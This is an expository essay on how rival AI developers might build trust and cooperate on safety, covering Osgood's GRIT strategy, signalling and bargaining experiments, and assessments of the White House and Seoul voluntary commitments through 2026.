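During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of reciprocal concessions in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, usually expanded as graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side makes a small concession without waiting for a negotiated deal, invites the other side to reciprocate, and makes larger concessions if it does. Osgood described this as "an arms race in reverse". The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the book.

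The party that begins should match the risk of each step to the response it has received so far. For example, Alder might publish the results of one hacking test, and publish the full set only after Birch does something comparable. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, from science and culture to law and disarmament. Varying the steps keeps a company from making repeated concessions in the area where they would harm it most.

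Another rule is that the opponent should be unable to predict the area, place or time of a step before its announcement. This makes it harder for the opponent to prepare to exploit a concession or demand it in advance as a right. Once the party has chosen a step, it should announce it publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. The other side can respond with a different kind of step. For example, Birch could respond to Alder's published test by sharing an accident report.

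Osgood insisted that the party must sincerely intend to reduce tension, because allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence. Finally, the party should keep making concessions for a considerable time, even if the other side does not respond at once or a quarrel breaks out elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the rule about matching risk to the response, but a party whose offers go unanswered can follow both rules by continuing with small steps and holding back the larger ones. According to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, Osgood expanded his list to ten criteria in 1980 and put much greater emphasis on protecting the first mover against a rival's defection.

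### What happened in 1963

According to The Diplomat (2014), President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963 that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. The Soviet government printed the speech in full in newspapers with a combined circulation of 10 million, and stopped jamming a Voice of America recording of it. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a US-backed plan to send United Nations observers to Yemen. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, within five days of the speech the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to install a direct communications line. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

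In a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni read these events as support for the view that symbolic gestures could lower tension enough to make negotiation possible. He suggested that the process slowed that autumn because American officials worried that public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected, and an election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so Washington had to reciprocate or damage the new mood, and it risked losing control of the pace. A developer that starts a series of concessions could face the same difficulty, since its rival may answer with a proposal that the developer does not want to match.

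This is only one case, and it doesn't show that GRIT caused the thaw. Both governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier and had strong reasons to negotiate anyway. It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Harvard's Belfer Center describes Kennedy as familiar with the book, and Bidgood found it listed among Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had heard of GRIT only much later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Many of the gestures also required little sacrifice, and neither side gave up anything that closed off its future options.

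### Testing the strategy in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT under more controlled conditions. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against what they took to be another person. The opponent actually followed one of four programmed strategies. Under GRIT, it stated its general intent, announced specific choices and sometimes retaliated when players exploited it. A competitive version used announcements to deceive. The other two strategies were Tit for Tat without announcements and a control that cooperated half the time.

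GRIT produced more cooperation than the other three strategies, from groups as well as individuals. The group result matters for companies because earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. The advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four strategies cooperated consistently and without announcements. GRIT may therefore have helped mainly by starting cooperation sooner.

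In a similar experiment, 48 people played against a simulated opponent who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After the tenth round, some received a handwritten note promising to cooperate if they did. Others received a note promising to cooperate regardless, because both players would earn most that way, and the rest received nothing. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit. In another experiment, with 120 people, adding Tit for Tat to GRIT worked no better than GRIT alone.

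These results favour announcing a concession and then making it, rather than making every step conditional. But the players had little at stake, and their opponent followed a fixed programme. A real rival could cooperate through thirty easy rounds and then defect when the stakes were high. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, criticises GRIT for having no mechanism to ensure that a party stays trustworthy as the stakes rise.

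### Which concessions are convincing

A company often does not know what its rival stands to gain. In the first version of the game, mutual compliance was worth 4 and ignoring the rule alone was worth 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, ignoring the rule alone was worth 5. Alder may have no way to know whether Birch would gain 3 or 5 by ignoring the rule alone. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) asked when one side can show that it is trustworthy. It can do so with a costly signal, an act that a party in bad faith would not consider worth taking. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

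Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version. With their payments converted into points, a benign player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. A hostile player instead gets 3 for defecting alone and 2 if both cooperate, with the other payoffs unchanged, so it prefers to exploit a cooperator. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, which sets that round's stakes relative to the second.

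Suppose each player has a one in three chance of being benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign in the first round gives up α points whatever the other does, but can gain 2 points in the second round by exploiting a benign player who now trusts it. That gain averages 2/3 of a point, so pretending is worthwhile only if α is below 2/3. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains α now and 2 later if the other is benign, and loses α if the other is hostile, so cooperating is worthwhile only if α is below 2. A first concession with stakes (α) between 2/3 and 2 will therefore separate the two types. Hostile players will also make a smaller concession, and even benign players will not risk a larger one.

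When the parties trust each other less, the first concession has to be smaller. If each player has only a 10% chance of being benign, the same calculation puts α between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd is right that, in theory, some suitable first step exists however little the parties trust each other, but the range becomes so narrow that a real company could easily miss it.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, and varied both the initial trust and the stakes. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after a first round with intermediate stakes. Of the cooperative first moves, benign players made fewer than 60% at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But overall, players cooperated much less than predicted. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate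 stakes. The experimenters had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, so this result is discouraging for rivals who begin with deep suspicion.

The size of a concession also matters less than whether a dishonest developer would find it harder to make than an honest one. A developer might give a billion dollars to safety research, but a rich company that planned to skip its tests could give the same amount just as easily. Publishing test results whatever they show is a better signal, because it does the most damage to a developer with something to hide. Admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-level access, works in the same way. A dishonest company can promise to act responsibly and lose almost nothing until someone checks.

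### When a rival's offer loses its value

Even a real concession may fail to build trust because of who makes it. In 1988 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent has offered it. Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for large nuclear arms reductions by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of the pedestrians thought it fair or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

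The researchers found a similar effect at Stanford University during a dispute over its investments in apartheid South Africa. Students valued proposals, including the one the university eventually adopted, more highly while the proposals were hypothetical. In a later experiment, Israelis rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when the experimenters attributed it to Palestinians.

Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) treats reactive devaluation as a barrier to settlement in its own right. Psychologists have suggested that people may feel a deal's losses more strongly than its gains, or may believe that they see the dispute objectively and that a fair offer from a biased opponent must contain a trick. Some suspicion is rational, since a rich company may propose safeguards that its rivals cannot afford. The evidence for a bias is that people rated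 identical terms lower when an opponent proposed them, even though they could examine the terms' effects for themselves.

Reactive devaluation works against GRIT, because Osgood wanted the conceding party to announce its concession publicly as its own initiative. One possible remedy is to ask the other side which of several concessions it would value most before offering any of them. It then finds it harder to dismiss the one it chose. *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation* (Ward, Disston and colleagues, 2008) examines a second possible remedy, acknowledging the other side. Alder could tell Birch that it was offering a shorter test because Birch had persuaded it that eight weeks would delay urgent security fixes. Birch might then see the offer as something it had won. The survey of pedestrians suggests a third remedy, having a neutral party present the proposal, since the plan lost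 far less support when it appeared to come from neutral analysts than when it came from Gorbachev.

### Trading across three issues

Alder and Birch negotiated over a single rule, so any change in its length or strictness that pleased one was likely to displease the other. Companies that negotiate over several issues can trade across them, each yielding on what matters less to it in return for gains on what matters more. Suppose companies A, B and C must settle how strict outside testing should be, whether to disclose incidents publicly or only to one another, and whether to limit the release of open weights. Each has 100 points to divide among the outcomes it wants.

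| Issue | A wants | B wants | C wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Strict: 60 | Light: 20 | Light: 30 |
| Incident disclosure | Public: 30 | Private: 60 | Private: 10 |
| Open weights | Limits: 10 | No limits: 20 | No limits: 60 |

If the three companies meet halfway on every issue, each gets half of what it wants, or 50 points. They all do better with strict testing, private disclosure and no limits on open weights. A then gets 60 points for testing. B gets 60 for disclosure and 20 for open weights, or 80 in all, and C gets 10 and 60 for the same two issues, or 70. Of the eight possible agreements that settle every issue entirely one way or the other, only this one gives all three companies more than 50.

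They would not find it by voting on one issue at a time. B and C would outvote A on all three and get 100 points each, leaving A with nothing. A would then leave if its outside option, what it gets without a deal, was worth anything. The standard would no longer bind one of B and C's main competitors, so it might be worth much less than 100 points to each of them.

A's outside option also affects how much the others have to concede. If A could get 65 points by staying out, the package worth 60 would not be enough. B and C could match the 65 by agreeing to make one-sixth of the incident reports public, assuming that this is worth one-sixth as much as publishing them all. B would then get 70 points and C about 68. Offering A limits on open weights instead would be worse for B and C, because those limits matter little to A and a lot to C.

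The example assumes that the companies are honest about their priorities, but they may exaggerate how much they care about an issue to get more for conceding it. It also treats the issues as separate, though they may be connected. If anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, A may consider strict testing more important, or less useful. The points also measure only what the companies want, so they leave out any harm that private disclosure might cause to a hospital that uses B's model.

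The psychologist Carsten De Dreu (2014) argues that negotiators reach agreements of this kind when they combine concern for their own interests with respect for the other side. Reaching them takes mental effort, and it is easier when negotiators take a long view and focus on interests rather than opening positions. He recommends settings with little pressure, whereas companies that negotiate in public a week before a major launch are under heavy pressure.

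### A single text and a mediator

The single negotiating text is a method for finding such a package without asking each side to respond to a rival's offer. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher promoted it and described it with William Ury in *Getting to Yes* (1981). A mediator asks the parties about their needs, then writes a draft that belongs to none of them. The parties say what is wrong with the draft, and the mediator revises it until further changes no longer seem to help. The mediator asks them to accept or reject it only at that point. The United States used this method at Camp David in 1978, writing some 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed.

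In the three-company example, the mediator might begin with a draft that meets everyone halfway. A complains most about testing, so the mediator makes the tests strict. In the next draft, the mediator addresses B's main complaint, about disclosure, and in the last, C's main complaint, about open weights.

| Draft | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on all three issues | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict testing, the rest halfway | 80 | 40 | 35 |
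| Strict testing, private disclosure, open weights halfway | 65 | 70 | 40 |
| Strict testing, private disclosure, no limits on open weights | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The second draft is worse than the first for B and C, and the third is still worse for C. If the mediator had asked for approval after every change, the process would have stopped at the first revision. A also loses points in each of the last two drafts, although it ends above 50. The parties can accept these temporary losses because none has committed to anything yet.

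A mediator can also learn things that rivals would not tell each other. A could tell the mediator in confidence that it cares little about open weights, without giving B and C a reason to offer less for that concession. Reactive devaluation is also less of a problem because the mediator writes the proposals. But the parties have to trust the mediator with their secrets and believe that it is impartial. At Camp David, the United States had strong interests of its own and could offer both sides aid. A government that mediated between AI developers might also have its own interests, for example as a customer of one of them. No mediator can help if every possible deal leaves some party worse off than its outside option.

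### Models made for AI developers

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied the two-player game to AI developers. A company cooperates if it invests enough in safety, security and the study of social effects, and otherwise defects. They identified five conditions that favour cooperation, each of which corresponds to a number in the game between Alder and Birch. High trust means a high p, the estimated chance that the other company will comply. Shared upside means that both get more than 4 if both comply. Low exposure means that a company complying alone gets more than 0. Low advantage means that a company ignoring the rule alone gets less than 3, and shared downside means that both get less than 2 if both ignore it. Changing any one of these four payoffs by one point in the direction described lowers the necessary trust from 2/3 to 1/2.

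OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries of conditions that make cooperation easier. Electronics manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder risked little if competitors didn't switch, because European rules kept products with lead out of the market. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, since its product would not fit most devices. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American power companies created a body to inspect their plants because a failure at one plant could harm all the companies.

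If a company has less to gain by breaking a shared safety rule, its rivals have more reason to trust it, and their trust makes its own cooperation more worthwhile. A stronger incentive to break the rule can likewise reduce both trust and cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because saving a little time can then change who is ahead. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

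Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that later entrants often do better. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they do not believe, and they warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling. They admit that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may defect without meaning to, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Their definition of responsible development is also a problem because it refers to risks that most people would consider tolerable. Developers who disagree about open weights disagree about which risks are tolerable, so each could believe that it was cooperating and that the other had defected.

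*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and penalties to the game. In its simulated race, two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The developers belong to a population of 100 in which the less successful tend to copy the more successful, rather than calculate the best strategy.

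The outcome depends on the probability of disaster, r. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − r. They therefore do better than two safe developers when 1.5(1 − r) is greater than 1, which means r is below about 33%. When r is above about 78%, disaster is so likely that safe strategies spread without any rule. Between these values, safe developers would do better together, but unsafe strategies spread because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

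A penalty for all unsafe work can help in this middle range. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) had already explored sanctions and rewards in the same race. But when the risk is low, a general penalty also discourages fast development that would have benefited both developers, and regulators may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and the penalty, a reduction in speed, applies only to a developer that breaks it. Either the other developer imposes the penalty, which also slows its own work, or an outside institution does.

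Some simulated developers refuse to promise and openly take risks, while others promise and cheat. When the danger is in the middle range, the most useful strategy is to promise, work safely with a partner that has also promised, punish it if it cheats, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses. A developer that refuses therefore cannot take advantage of a safe one. Unsafe work becomes less common in this range when developers can use this strategy, but open risk-taking still prevails when the danger is low. Cheats survive when punishing them harms the punisher too much for the effect it has.

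Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments with penalties can avoid over-regulation. This is evidence only for promises backed by a sanction. Sanctions are also easier to apply in the simulation than in practice. In the simulation, a partner can see a breach after one round and slow the offender down. A real developer may hide a skipped test for months, and its rivals have few lawful ways to delay its next model. Han and colleagues study pairs and expect larger groups to behave similarly, but in a larger group each company may wait for another to do the punishing.

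The most important omission is harm to outsiders. In this race, an unsafe developer loses its winnings if it causes a disaster, but the public is unharmed, which is why fast, unsafe work can count as the best result for society. If the probability of disaster is 20%, for example, two unsafe developers do 1.2 times as well as two safe ones. That advantage would disappear if each disaster also did the public harm equal to two-thirds of the prize's value. With any greater harm, the developers' freedom to refuse the promise would leave society worse off.

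## The White House and Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2025

Rival AI developers made their first major joint safety promises to a government. In May 2023, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met technology leaders to stress that companies were responsible for the safety of their products. Two months later, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection agreed to a common list of commitments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

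The parties drafted the list in private, so outsiders can only infer from the wording who wanted what, but their bargaining positions are easier to see. The administration could not pass a law on its own, and it was still preparing an executive order on AI. Members of Congress had introduced a series of bills in the preceding weeks. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) judged the commitments much weaker than those bills and pointed out that they could serve as a reason to delay tougher laws. Companies that signed accepted mild terms when Congress might have imposed strict ones. The administration quickly got a public result and a text to take abroad. O'Brien and Miller, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, report that it had already consulted a number of other countries about the commitments.

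Any concessions were therefore between each company and the government. No company made its promise conditional on a rival keeping the same promise, and the text included no way to respond if a rival broke it.

### Wording that opponents could share

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), and to work towards sharing information about risks. They would protect model weights, reward people who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would also publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study AI's effects on society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

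Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs secret. All three could sign because the security commitment covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were already guarding such weights, and Meta could keep publishing because the commitment no longer applied to a model's weights once Meta had released them.

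The companies also avoided choosing between their rival rankings of risk, because the list of dangers to test for included all their priorities. Biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves appear beside bias and discrimination. No company had to drop a priority, whereas a trade across issues would have required each to give way on something. The text also set no minimum amount of testing for any danger.

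Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so it affected no product already on the market. A company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could release several improved versions before one came under the commitments. The White House changed this wording for the September signatories, who promised to apply the terms to any model more powerful than their own best. This brought in weaker developers but gave each company a different threshold.

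Other phrases left decisions to the companies, which would involve governments and researchers "as appropriate" and report on dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to do so. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The United States still relies mainly on self-regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes another set of voluntary White House commitments, which six companies signed in September 2026.

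### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess this. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

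Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits their finding that eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company met the indicator for joining a forum where firms could share information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but Wang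 and colleagues could not confirm that members shared information about risks there.

These scores reflect what companies disclosed more than what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. Some high scores are also weak evidence of what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because half of them made no models that produced sound or images and so passed automatically.

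The study also does not show whether signing changed how companies behaved. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited how they already worked. If so, the signatories' compliance gave rivals little reason to trust them.

### The Seoul procedure

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. A few weeks later, Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul and announced a new set of corporate promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

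AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the first sixteen signatories. They were a more varied group than the White House signatories. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more organisations had joined by February 2025.

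The signatories agreed on a procedure, which the invented company Alder could apply to hacking as follows. Alder assesses what its model can do before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains its choice. Alder might choose five of the twenty simulated networks. It then describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, and the steps it will take if a model reaches it. Alder may continue developing the model or release it only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk that low, Alder must not develop or deploy the model at all. It must also assign staff and resources to the work, and publish the plan as a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

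The Seoul promise to hold back a model went well beyond the White House text. But how much it restricts a company depends on the threshold that company sets for itself. If Birch sets its threshold at eighteen networks, a model that breaks into ten will trigger safeguards at Alder but not at Birch, and both companies will have kept the promise.

The signatories agreed on the form of a safety framework and left the content to each company. They shared a general principle, that some risks are intolerable, and postponed the particular rule. Mistral and Anthropic could both sign because neither had to accept the other's view of which risks were intolerable. Sunstein described almost the reverse, where people accept a particular rule and leave out the reasons. The security terms referred to unreleased weights, as they had in 2023.

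Companies used this freedom in the frameworks that followed. For example, Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, while the Emirati company G42 refers to capabilities that "could facilitate" biological threats. A model that helped someone make a pathogen, but no more than existing models do, could meet G42's description but not Meta's. Meta's approach reflects the view that withholding a model does little good if attackers already have an equivalent. Under G42's wording, the company doesn't have to prove that attackers lack one.

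No outside body was responsible for checking the frameworks. Signatories only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing their risks and compliance. They could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the public benefit. They were still supposed to share more with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

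Governments intended to supply some of the missing content. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the European Union set out at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the Paris meeting. At the end of 2025, developers were still using their own thresholds.

### What the companies published

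Before the Paris summit, the research organisation GovAI argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the credibility of the summit series depended on participants keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the sixteen original signatories and found that most missed at least part of their commitments, with Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the tracker showed after the 10 February deadline that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

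More frameworks appeared during the year. By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had found twelve from the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

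METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents and records which parts each contains.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on a model's use | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

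Companies were more willing to describe how they would make a model safer than to name the point at which they would stop. Only nine of the twenty signatories had published a framework with capability thresholds, although thresholds were the core of the Seoul procedure. The frameworks also covered different risks. Cohere's dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly different from the catastrophes that Anthropic or Meta had in mind.

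METR's count shows whether an element is present but doesn't grade it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. All twelve frameworks include something about oversight according to METR's table, but seven of them scored zero for involving internal auditors.

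Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against older ones. They therefore calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice already found among its peers on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the gap does not come from a lack of known methods. Their assessment covers only documents, and a company may do either more or less than it promises.

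Two findings by Stelling and colleagues bear directly on trust. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly justifying the change. The Seoul text allowed signatories to change their frameworks, but they had promised to publish their reasons, so a rival could fairly treat an unexplained weakening as a breach. The researchers also found that several companies measure the risk of their own models against what competitors have already released, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

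Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each allow a new model to add up to 5% to the risk that existing models already pose. Alder releases a model that uses the whole allowance, Birch then adds 5% to the new total, and they keep alternating. After ten releases, neither company has exceeded its limit, but the risk is 63% higher than at the start, an increase that a fixed threshold would have prevented.

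### The position in 2026

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey responses from five of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

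A developer that disagrees with the institute's values could object to some of the marking. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and whether it took part in the institute's own survey. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The grades therefore partly measure agreement with the people who award them, and small differences between companies deserve little attention.

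Changes to the companies' own pledges are stronger evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

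In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Such conditions can be reasonable, but no company committed to moving first, which left the developers in the same deadlock as two Tit for Tat players who have both defected. The proposals also did not define what would start or end a pause.

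### Chinese signatures and parallel action

Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the same commitments at Seoul as Western developers, despite the widest difference in values among the signatories. The research institute Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes China as defining AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, whereas Western governments start from rights and democratic values. Zhipu signed a text about severe risks even though China did not join the summit's ministerial statement on the same subject.

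One clause made this easier by having companies set thresholds with input from trusted bodies, including their "home governments" as appropriate. The text defined a home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, so Zhipu could consult Beijing and Anthropic could consult Washington without either accepting the other government's idea of safety.

Zhipu still had not published its promised framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The institute's reviewers criticised Chinese developers for leaving the most serious risks to their government. China already requires developers to register and test models, so they have less need for a public framework of their own. This is only a partial defence, because China's early AI rules were mainly about controlling information online. Mistral's record shows that the failure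 is not limited to Chinese companies.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made separate AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed industry body. They promised to organise safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Much of this overlaps with the White House and Seoul commitments, but the companies made their promises to a Chinese body and took on no obligations to American developers.

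Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, defends this kind of arrangement between the two countries in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), calling it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI systems because its own security required it, whatever the other did. He thinks that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that trust is unrealistic and unnecessary.

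The first game between Alder and Birch shows when this could work. Suppose the players are two countries, and ignoring the rule carries an expected loss of 3 points from accidents at home. If the other country complies, complying is worth 4 and ignoring the rule is worth 0, down from 3. If the other country does not comply, complying is worth 0 and ignoring the rule is worth −1, down from 2. Complying is better in both cases, so neither country needs to know what the other will do. The same is true for any expected loss above 2.

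The argument is weaker when other countries bear some of the damage. If half of the damage from an accident fell on them, each side would count only 1.5 points of it, and would comply only if it put the chance of the other complying above one in six. That is still far below the two-thirds required in the original game. But a government that expected the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage might value ignoring the rule much more.

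Sheehan says talks between the countries should make systems safer on both sides and let each side know what the other is doing. Researchers could share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. He accepts that this knowledge may also help a rival build better models, so he wants to share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably qualify.

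On the second purpose, he argues that governments with no information will assume the worst. American officials could not just believe a Chinese statement that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but they could judge from detailed questions whether their counterparts understood the risk and had worked on safeguards. This would give them useful confidence in the other side's competence, though a competent rival may still decide to skip a test.

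Sheehan also opposes any deal that gives China access to American chips in return for doing more on safety, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make anyone safer. His objection is persuasive for research, which depends on sustained effort, but weaker for acts that outsiders can check. If a Chinese developer published a full set of hacking tests only to get better access to chips, the results would still be informative.

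Sheehan writes about governments acting in parallel, but the Seoul signatories had already tried something similar as companies. Each acted alone under its own rules and faced no penalty for doing nothing. Most developers that had their own reasons to write frameworks did so, but eight of the twenty signatories had not produced a framework for severe risks by the end of 2025. Sheehan concedes that parallel action may not be enough, and judging by the record after Seoul, it seems to have the least effect when a developer sees little danger in its own models.

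## Rivals that share information and test each other's models

Each Seoul signatory wrote its framework alone and received nothing from its rivals in return. In two smaller arrangements, companies exchange something directly with competitors, and each can see at least part of what it gets back. Six companies warn one another about flaws and threats through an industry body. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found.

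### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined later. One of the Forum's original tasks was to set up secure channels for sharing information about AI risks, but the members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies had spent the previous year settling what the agreement would cover and what legal protection they needed.

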